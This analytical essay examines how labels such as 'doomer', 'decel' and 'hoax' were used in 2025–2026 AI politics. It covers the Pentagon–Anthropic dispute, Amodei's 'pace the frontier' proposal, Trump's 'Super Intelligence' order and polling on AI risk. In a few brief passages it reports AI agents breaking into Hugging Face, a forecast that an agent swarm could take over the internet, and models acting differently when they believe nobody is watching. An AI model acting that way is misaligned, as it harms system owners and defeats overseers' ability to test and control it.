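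Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the following week in a public statement. He listed the company's points of agreement with the Trump administration, including its support for much of the White House's AI plan, and mentioned a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. He noted that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and said it would be foolish for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

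In Adler-Nissen's terms, Amodei's reply was stigma rejection. He accepted that damaging American leadership in AI or crushing start-ups would be shameful, but denied doing either. SANE's leaders had replied similarly. For a company that sold to the government, this was safer than defending fear of its own product as reasonable, but it did not challenge the administration's standard for judging the company.

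The same week, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major donor to Democratic causes, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" in AI. Sacks answered by pointing to the money Hoffman had spent against Trump. The endorsement may have hurt Anthropic more than it helped among Republicans, because it let Sacks present a disagreement about AI as a partisan one.

The exchange seems to have done Anthropic little harm at the time. The company kept its government agreement. Businesses were evidently willing to buy its AI despite a co-founder's fear of the technology, as Amodei reported that annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

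### Thiel and Huang

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, used stronger language. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy rules the world before its end. In recordings obtained by The Washington Post, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Thiel had once been a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

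Thiel argued that frightened people would accept a world government that promised to protect them from catastrophe, and that such a government would be worse than the dangers it guarded against. A secular version of this argument deserves an answer from anyone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because enforcing a ban would require powerful inspectors. Nuclear treaties suggest that inspection need not lead to tyranny, though computers are harder to monitor than uranium. Comparing an opponent to the Antichrist makes that discussion much harder, because people don't look for a compromise with someone they consider evil. There is no sign that the lectures did Yudkowsky any material harm.

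On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" taken from science fiction. He argued that constant pessimism was discouraging the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. A great deal of investment in AI buys Nvidia's chips, which train most advanced AI models. Some investment does make AI safer, for example by making it more reliable, but much of it makes AI more capable, which is what worries the people he was criticizing.

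Nvidia could have ruined companies whose leaders talked about extinction by refusing them chips. Instead, two months before the podcast, it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, although Huang had been publicly disagreeing with Amodei for months. The label did not keep a successful company from getting capital, at least at the richest end of the technology industry.

People who used the label gained influence over policy. Issue One, which campaigns against the power of money in politics, noted that by July 2026 Huang and Marc Andreessen both sat on a White House advisory council, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Such a position makes it easier to impose Link and Phelan's third and fourth conditions, separation and loss of status, but membership alone does not show that anyone on the council used it that way.

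### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic received the heaviest penalty of the period in February 2026, over its terms of use rather than warnings about superintelligence. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's AI, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Defense officials replied that a contractor should not decide how the military could use a product within the law.

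Neither side gave way by the department's deadline of February 27. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that designation for suppliers it suspects of links to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case went on.

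A comparison with OpenAI suggests that the government's action against Anthropic was not punishment for "doomer" views. Sam Altman had also warned for years that AI might end human civilization, yet OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had refused the department's terms and had poor relations with the administration. A Fortune headline that June attributed Anthropic's clashes with the government to "a decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington."

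Sacks's attacks may have made it easier to punish Anthropic by giving officials a low opinion of the company before the dispute began. Oppenheimer's Communist past may have similarly prejudiced officials against him. Testing this would require evidence of what officials said to one another in private. The public record shows that a company can be punished severely for restraint in how its products are used, but contains much less evidence about the penalties for predicting catastrophe.

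### Mythos and review before release

While the lawsuits continued, another Anthropic product, Claude Mythos Preview, changed the discussion in Washington. The company announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organizations, mainly so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before someone else found them.

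The people who maintain a program can check whether a reported flaw in it is real, whereas nobody can confirm a warning about extinction in advance. That difference matters because critics of AI companies had often called frightening claims a form of advertising, and a model too dangerous to sell might look like a perfect example. Software flaws were also the kind of demonstrable risk that Lutnick had told the renamed institute to study.

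In response, the White House considered whether the government should review powerful models before their release. A year earlier, Vance had warned against overly cautious regulation, and people who proposed such reviews could expect to be called "decels." The White House pulled a planned executive order in May, and Trump signed an order in June. The reversals suggest that the administration had not decided how cautious to be.

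Even so, an administration that had mocked the fear of AI for more than a year was now seriously discussing a form of restraint. A label can damage a group's standing without stopping its opponents from adopting part of its program for their own reasons. Officials could still think Yudkowsky was a crank, since they only had to believe that a model could help attackers break into banks. Similarly, the government suspended nuclear weapons tests in 1958 while advocates of a test ban were still under suspicion.

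The mockery continued in August 2026, when Sacks, who had left his post as special adviser, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," referring to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. This was at least an objection to a policy. A licensing office might well be slow, and delay is a real drawback. Fortune replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

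## Company leaders ask for a slower pace and the president calls the alarm a hoax, September to December 2026

Weeks after Sacks mocked the idea of a "DMV for AI," the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower development across their industry, which would affect them more than a licensing office would. President Trump replied that the danger was a hoax.

### A resignation and an essay

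Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither company "is acting responsibly." He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

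ABC7 called Coxon a safety researcher, but Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, described him as a researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. If Constantin is right, Coxon had been helping make the models more capable, and Andreessen's complaint about researchers who "are paid to be doomers" would not really apply to him.

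Colleagues at both companies responded publicly. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable." On September 10 a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. Constantin reported that Trump was worried about losing to China and put the American lead at about a year.

Two days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm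 with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cost the world hundreds of billions of dollars. That forecast is easier to check than one about extinction because it has a deadline and describes measurable damage.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
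2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

Amodei called this *pacing the frontier*, meaning deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. He distanced himself from people who had asked for a pause in 2023, arguing that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Advocates of the 2023 pause could answer that laws, treaties and inspection methods also take years to build,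 and that nobody needed a powerful model to start on those.

Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed and said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Altman then clarified that "we do not mean 'stopping'" and that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*).

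Nobody can observe how fast progress "otherwise could be," so a company could claim to be pacing itself whatever it did. This restraint was very mild and fell far short of what many people who had been called doomers wanted. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that a slower version of the same method would still end in disaster. He wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

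### The "Hoax Buster"

On Sunday, September 13, Trump told reporters that he would not downplay concerns about AI. The next day he downplayed them in a series of posts on Truth Social. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, like the investigation of his ties to Russia and his impeachments, and called himself the "Hoax Buster." According to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), he also mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel."

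The same day, Jensen Huang interrupted a live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles to take a call from President Trump. The hosts of the technology podcast *All-In*, who include David Sacks, run the conference. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump told thousands of executives, investors and founders over speakerphone that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax and that "the robots will not be taking over." The audience gave him a raucous reception.

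People still used the older insult, "doomer." SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?* reproduces the headline of a CNN story from that month, "AI and the end of humanity? OK, 'doomer' says one Trump official." "OK, 'doomer'" imitates "OK boomer," which young people use to dismiss their elders' opinions. A headline writer may have added the joke, so the headline is better evidence that CNN's readers knew the word than of what the official said.

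A week later Trump came closer to making an argument. He wrote that the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone were "the same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. A forecaster's past errors are a good reason to trust that forecaster less, but Trump named nobody who had made both predictions. In the same post, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he promised to be careful and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in" if necessary. But prosecutors can act only when somebody has broken a law, and the company leaders were asking for laws that did not yet exist.

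### From a mistaken forecast to a conspiracy

Officials' accusations had become more serious over the previous year. In August 2025 Sacks accused the doomers of bad judgment, and by January 2026 he was accusing them of unintentionally harming the country. "Conspiracy" and "hoax" are more serious accusations because they imply deliberate deception. Basu described the president as accusing the doomers of sabotaging both America and his own legacy.

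The race with China made this step easier. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once an administration treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can oppose a slowdown as a danger to the country. Anyone who asks for a slowdown then appears to side with the enemy. Trump claimed only that China was pleased, not that it had organized anything, but he was less careful to excuse sincere people than Reagan had been during the nuclear freeze campaign.

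He also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. This was a good question, and one possible answer is that the executives believed what they were saying. The question is also hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, which assumes that the rules would enrich them.

On September 11, Sacks and his co-hosts spent much of an episode of *All-In* on Coxon's warning and suggested that the alarm was a "psyop," or psychological operation, meaning an organized effort to manipulate what people believe. They connected it with the November elections and with the threat that free, open-source models posed to the companies' business. Five days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

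The timing gave some support to the suspicion of a campaign. Trent, who shared that suspicion, noted that Coxon's resignation, a report by Anthropic on the misuse of its models, Amodei's essay and his rivals' agreement all came within days of one another. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But one event may have led to the next. Coxon's resignation alarmed Washington, which would have given Amodei a reason to publish an essay he had been working on. Companies also often coordinate their announcements without anyone lying.

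Other facts fit the theory badly. Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which would have been an odd message for the company to arrange shortly before asking investors for money. Musk and Altman had opposed each other in court that year, so they were unlikely to join a secret campaign together, although they might have shared an interest in this one. The break-in at Hugging Face was real, whether or not anyone exploited it. Sacks's charge of an "orchestrated" campaign was a guess without messages or payments connecting Coxon to the people who gained from his resignation.

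The guess came from someone with influence, though. Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Sacks co-chaired the president's science council after leaving his White House post and still had direct access to Trump. Another *All-In* host, David Friedberg, sat on the same council, and people were mentioning a third, Chamath Palihapitiya, as a possible AI czar. Employees of AI companies feared that warnings about catastrophe would come to count as opposition to Trump. That would matter more than any single insult, because a Republican official who agreed with the warnings would then risk his reputation as a Republican.

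### Disagreement inside the administration

Trump's advisers were less united than his posts suggested. The Atlantic described Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as open to regulation, according to Raw Story. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to stay out of the way.

Vice President Vance was somewhere between them. On the day of the hoax posts, he said that the administration was "concerned" about AI and that there were "obviously risks." He wanted to regulate "smartly," but he was uneasy that so many AI companies were begging the government for rules, which felt to him "a little bit" like a Trojan horse. Hashim and colleagues quote a sharper version, in which Vance said that people who were creating Frankenstein should not ask the government for regulation, because "if you're building Frankenstein, number one,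 you should stop."

Vance probably meant this as a rebuke to the companies rather than as a policy. But taken literally, it goes further than anything Amodei or Altman had proposed, since they wanted to slow down and Vance told them to stop if their own warnings were true. No one called him a decel for saying this on a podcast's stage, perhaps because he directed it at the companies and asked nothing of the government.

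The administration's actions were also mixed. Earlier in the year, it had considered a plan to review powerful models before release, allowing 90 days for each review. According to Basu, Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI. In September, though, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests it did not believe every warning about AI was a hoax.

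### "Go ahead and pace the frontier"

Sacks's most interesting reply to Amodei and Altman was a challenge. Hashim and colleagues reprint it at length, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. If the companies' unreleased models are frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should slow down.
2. They can do so already, because they set the frontier. If they all agree not to build superintelligence, nobody will build it.
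3. Asking for their preferred regulations first will look like blackmail of the public.
4. So if they do not slow down, their warning was a bid for regulatory capture, or "an election-season psyop."

The weak point is the last step, which assumes that a company would stop if it believed its own warning. Suppose two leading companies, A and B, can each slow down or race, and both believe the danger is real. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is, with A's value first.

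| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies like joint restraint best. But a company that slows alone gets the worst result, because its rival takes its customers and builds the dangerous system anyway. If company A expects company B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing, so it races. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Slowing is better only when *p* is more than one half. A sincere company that thinks its rival will probably race will therefore race too, as would a company that made up the warning, so an observer can't tell from that choice whether the warning was sincere.

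Sacks himself had given the main reason for A's doubts when he described five American companies that kept overtaking one another. A company that stops alone in such a race loses its place within months and hardly changes the danger.

His second step is stronger because he asked the companies to agree with one another, and in this table an agreement is enough. Once each company is sure that the other will slow, neither gains by breaking its word, so they need a way to check on each other more than they need a law. But if the only company still racing would capture an enormous market, racing alone might be worth 4 instead of 2. Racing would then beat slowing by 1 whatever the other company did, and a promise would hold only if somebody could punish the company that broke it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was talking to investors about a market of $30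 trillion, which suggests that the temptation to race is large.

Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly might be illegal. Amodei therefore called some useful kinds of coordination "legally challenging." People who wanted more regulation than Sacks did were also suspicious of this argument. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to organize safety talks without one. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. The Justice Department could have settled the matter easily, because it can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned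 agreement.

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. If Trump was right that the American lead was about a year, and Chinese companies kept up their present speed, American companies advancing at half speed would lose half a month of their lead every month, so it would last two years. In that time they would make one year's normal progress and gain one year for safety work, the low end of what Amodei wanted. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies advance partly by copying American ones, since they would then slow down too, but it would run out sooner if it was only a few months to begin with.

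### What the companies' reply leaves out

The table shows that a company can sincerely fear superintelligence and still build it, but not that any particular company is sincere or doing what it can. A company that makes this argument is also partly responsible for the situation it describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that Anthropic's lead "also accelerates the field," though he thinks the company's good example has more than made up for this.

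Real companies also have more than two choices. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and so had more room than anyone to give something up. He put it more bluntly in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), writing that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO." Delaying the share sale would not have immediately given a rival the lead. But it would have cost Anthropic money, and a company that has to spend billions of dollars on computers needs money to keep its place in the race.

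Anthropic was willing to take only one of the three steps in Amodei's plan alone, and that step, bringing in outside evaluators, did not slow anything. Evaluators can discover that a company is moving recklessly, but they can't make it stop. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and the evaluators had no such backing. Still, in the first version of the table, where companies would keep an agreement if they could trust each other, this is the step that makes trust possible, though its value depends on whether a second company takes it too.

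The companies had sometimes held a product back without waiting for rivals. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April. According to a photograph caption in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns shortly before the end of September. These decisions cost revenue, and they count against the claim that the warnings were only advertising. But a company can still use a withheld model to build the next one, so holding back a release does little to limit the recursive self-improvement that Amodei put first among his reasons for slowing down.

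A company that wanted to answer Sacks fully could publicly promise to stop specific experiments for a set period if two named rivals stopped them too and let the same evaluators check. It would lose almost nothing if the rivals refused, and a company that was bluffing would be reluctant to make the offer in case they accepted. Amodei's first essay came close, but it described what the industry should coordinate on without specifying what Anthropic would give up if others joined.

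### "Super Intelligence" and "THE ENEMY"

Trump had begun to rename the technology by September 21, when he wrote that he would "only encourage AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)!" On September 29 he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), he signed an executive order hours later directing federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" or "SI."

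The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing laws (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). On October 6 the Justice Department told its staff to use the new term, including in court filings "when appropriate."

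Two days later Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence," instead of what he called "the highly accepted new and more accurate term," to be "THE ENEMY!" He did not say what would happen to them. *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the order binds only federal agencies, that courts limit how far a president can press companies and newspapers, and that Axios had found the old term on some White House pages. The post "landed with a thud" among some of Trump's supporters, according to Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026).

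"Enemy" is a much harsher word than "doomer," but it probably did less to discredit people. Stigma, as Link and Phelan define it, begins when people single out a difference. In October 2026 almost everybody who talked about AI called it AI, including accelerationists, so the accusation couldn't separate "them" from "us." It had force only for federal employees, whose employer could tell them which words to write.

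The renaming is harder to interpret. On one reading, the president was honoring the pursuit of superintelligence, which would suggest that its builders were not in disgrace. He compared the technology favorably with the Industrial Revolution, named his order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, and had company leaders around him the day he signed it. Musk said his company's AI unit would become SpaceXSI.

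The other reading is that the old name had become a liability. Companies often rename products the public distrusts, and polls that month found most Americans worried about AI. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development." Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told Fox News that he liked "SI" because "'artificial' is not a very flattering thing." His remark supports this reading only slightly, since "artificial" was an unflattering word long before people feared extinction from AI.

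Trump's choice of the word "superintelligence" counts against a simple version of the liability reading. Somebody who wanted to calm the public would look for a bland name, as Britain and the United States did in 2025 when they replaced "safety" in the names of their AI institutes. "Superintelligence" is the word that people who fear extinction from AI use for the thing they fear. Jason Blazakis wrote in Talking Points Memo that it suggests doomsday to them, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

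The best explanation probably combines the two readings. Trump seems to have thought that AI had a bad reputation among voters and deserved a grand name. This fits fairly well with Adler-Nissen's third response to stigma, in which the target treats the discrediting mark as a source of pride. A direct test would be to show some people a policy that mentions "AI" and others the same policy with "SI," and compare how much each group likes it.

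Whatever its purpose, the new name makes restraint harder to discuss. People who want to ban superintelligence usually don't object to software that filters spam or reads X-rays. If the government calls all AI Super Intelligence, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all of it, and politicians can oppose it for that reason. The legal definition could write this confusion into law. If it covered only systems that exceed human ability, it would instead clear up the confusion and give advocates of restraint an official name for what they want to ban.

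The lunch on September 29 also produced a voluntary safety agreement, signed by Trump and six companies, that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

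Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, the president signed a document about controlling it. The document was close to what Sacks had asked for, with companies restraining themselves and no new law. If Basu's summary is fair, the word "optimism" meant that companies could take precautions as long as they stopped frightening people.

### Proposals for limits

Amodei returned to the subject in November, proposing that legislation require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily, and by then the company had begun working with embedded evaluators.

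Amodei also explained why Anthropic would not stop. He thought a halt was neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed people could build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added. In effect, he was answering Vance: he accepted that anyone building Frankenstein's monster should stop, but denied that Anthropic was building one. Outsiders can't easily check that denial, since Anthropic both assesses the danger and profits from continuing.

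Whether speed limits would amount to regulatory capture depends on their form. Trent had written that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat," meaning that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. A rule that held every company to the same rate of improvement would do this, because the leader would stay ahead for as long as the rule lasted. But a rule could instead set a ceiling on capability that a company could exceed only after passing a safety test. The most advanced company would reach the ceiling first and have to wait while its competitors caught up. A leader that wanted protection from competitors would be foolish to ask for such a ceiling unless it expected to pass the test more easily than they would, so much would depend on who wrote the test.

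## Whether the labels discredit or silence the people they are aimed at

In September 2026 the president of the United States told the country that fear of AI was a hoax. If language like that discredits warnings about AI, fewer people should have believed them afterwards. It might also make people dislike whoever gives the warning, or persuade people who agree with it to keep quiet. Both could happen even among people who believe AI is dangerous, since they might still not want to hire someone known as a doomer or be called one themselves.

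### Belief in the warning

In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults that month, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity," and 17 percent thought this almost certain, according to Hashim and colleagues. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Only 26 percent of respondents thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt.

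Hashim and colleagues also cite a survey, without naming the pollster, in which 60 percent of the electorate and 65 percent of swing voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers." They report that 60 percent wanted to slow AI development to make sure it was safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us." Unlike most questions about pace, this one includes the main objection to slowing down. But its wording also implies that a slower pace would make AI safe, which accelerationists dispute.

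Support for slowing AI development can depend heavily on how a poll words the question. From September 16 to 18, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults what American AI companies should do about the speed of research and development, and 55 percent chose slowing down or stopping. About a week later, Quinnipiac University offered 1,202 adults similar options but added that companies would slow down or stop "until [powerful AI systems'] safety can be evaluated," and 77 percent chose one of the two. Opinion probably didn't move by 22 points in a week. Some people seem to want a safety check more than a slower pace for its own sake.

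*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects these results and three others, from Fox News, AP-NORC, and The Economist with YouGov. The table gives percentages.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | Companies should slow down or stop | 55 | 68 | 41 |
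| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | Slow down or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77 | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 |

Only the Fox News poll came before the hoax posts, and its question differs from the later ones, so any comparison is rough. Still, there is no sign that the president persuaded Republicans to stop worrying. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was 54 percent in January, 54 percent in late September and 59 percent in October. Among Democrats it rose from 64 percent in January to 82 percent in October, so the gap between the parties grew from 10 points to 23.

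YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the same pattern over a longer period. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Three years of mockery from investors and officials did not reduce conservatives' concern, but it may have kept that concern from rising as it did among liberals. Liberals may also have become warier of AI because Trump embraced it.

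Either way, Democrats and Republicans now differ in how strongly they feel about the risks of AI. In a poll taken from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This gap gives some support to the fear among employees of AI companies that warnings would be seen as opposition to Trump.

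But Republicans were not enthusiastic about the president's position. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on the two days after the hoax posts, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, with 42 percent unsure. Asked what they prioritized in AI, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation, almost the same as Democrats. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

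However, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. People can dislike what a president does about AI and still trust the other party less.

### A worry that decides few votes

Fear that AI will cause human extinction has had little effect on which issues voters consider important. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, so fewer than one in ten of those who expected extinction ranked AI among their top two issues.

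The alarm over AI in September did little to make it a priority for voters. Hashim and colleagues reported that AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues. After the November elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was "literally the bottom option," at 1 percent, among the things that had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

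Stigma could explain a gap like this. A voter who privately expects a catastrophe might feel foolish naming it as a top concern, for fear of sounding like a doomer. But the pollster David Shor noted that AI was roughly tied with crime, which people aren't embarrassed to worry about. Voters may simply care most about prices and wages, or see nothing that a member of Congress could do about extinction. Some probably ticked "likely" without thinking about it much.

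The polls are also poor evidence about how the public sees the people who give warnings. None of the questions above was about doomers or whether the respondent would trust, hire or vote for one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many respondents must have held both views. If people can distrust company leaders and still worry about the dangers those leaders warn of, an insult like "doomer" could ruin someone's reputation without making the public less worried about AI.

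Polls also can't show whether people would have been even more concerned if nobody had used the labels. Only an experiment that assigns the label at random can answer that.

### What labels do in experiments

The closest experiments tested labels other than "doomer" and "decel." In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), the psychologist Michael Wood studied "conspiracy theory," a phrase politicians often use to dismiss allegations. In the first of two experiments, 150 people judged how likely various claims were to be true. Some saw the claims described as "conspiracy theories," others as "ideas." In the second, 802 people read an invented news article that called the accusations in a political scandal either a "conspiracy theory" or "corruption allegations." The label had no detectable effect on belief in either experiment.

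Wood suggested that films and novels may have made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now use the phrase "conspiracy theory" for ordinary suspicions as well as wild ones. Something similar may have happened to "doomer," which some people worried about AI cheerfully apply to themselves. Wood's null result, from 802 people, rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one.

*The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), by Nadia Bashir and colleagues, studied stereotypes of people and found more harm. Participants described typical feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric, and were less willing to associate with activists who fitted that description. In the last study, everyone read the same article urging a more sustainable way of life. Some were told that its author was a typical environmentalist who held protest rallies, others that the author was a milder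 activist who organized fundraising events, and the rest read a description that did not mention activism. Readers were less inclined to adopt the recommended behavior when the author was the stereotypical activist.

The two papers are consistent if a label harms a person's standing more than it harms the credibility of their claims. Readers can judge whether a scandal sounds plausible, but they also consider whether following someone's advice would make them resemble that person. On this account, calling a scientist a doomer would hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger but might make people less willing to join the scientist's campaign. As in Link's 1987 experiment on former mental patients, the label should do the most harm among people who already accept the stereotype, in this case that doomers are cranks.

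Applying these findings to "doomer" is an extrapolation, since neither Wood nor Bashir and colleagues studied the word. Bashir and colleagues also varied what the activist did, so their result may reflect reactions to rallies more than to names. To test the word itself, researchers could give everyone the same article about AI risk but describe its author to different readers as an "AI doomer," an "AI safety researcher" or a "computer scientist." They could then ask whether readers believe the article, support the law it proposes, and would hire or fund the author. If the label cut support for the law from 60 to 55 percent, researchers would need about 1,500 readers of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Investors and congressional staff would be more informative participants than the general public, but much harder to recruit in such numbers.

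### Elections as a test

Elections are a less controlled test with higher stakes. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. These political committees can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supported light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its biggest donors.

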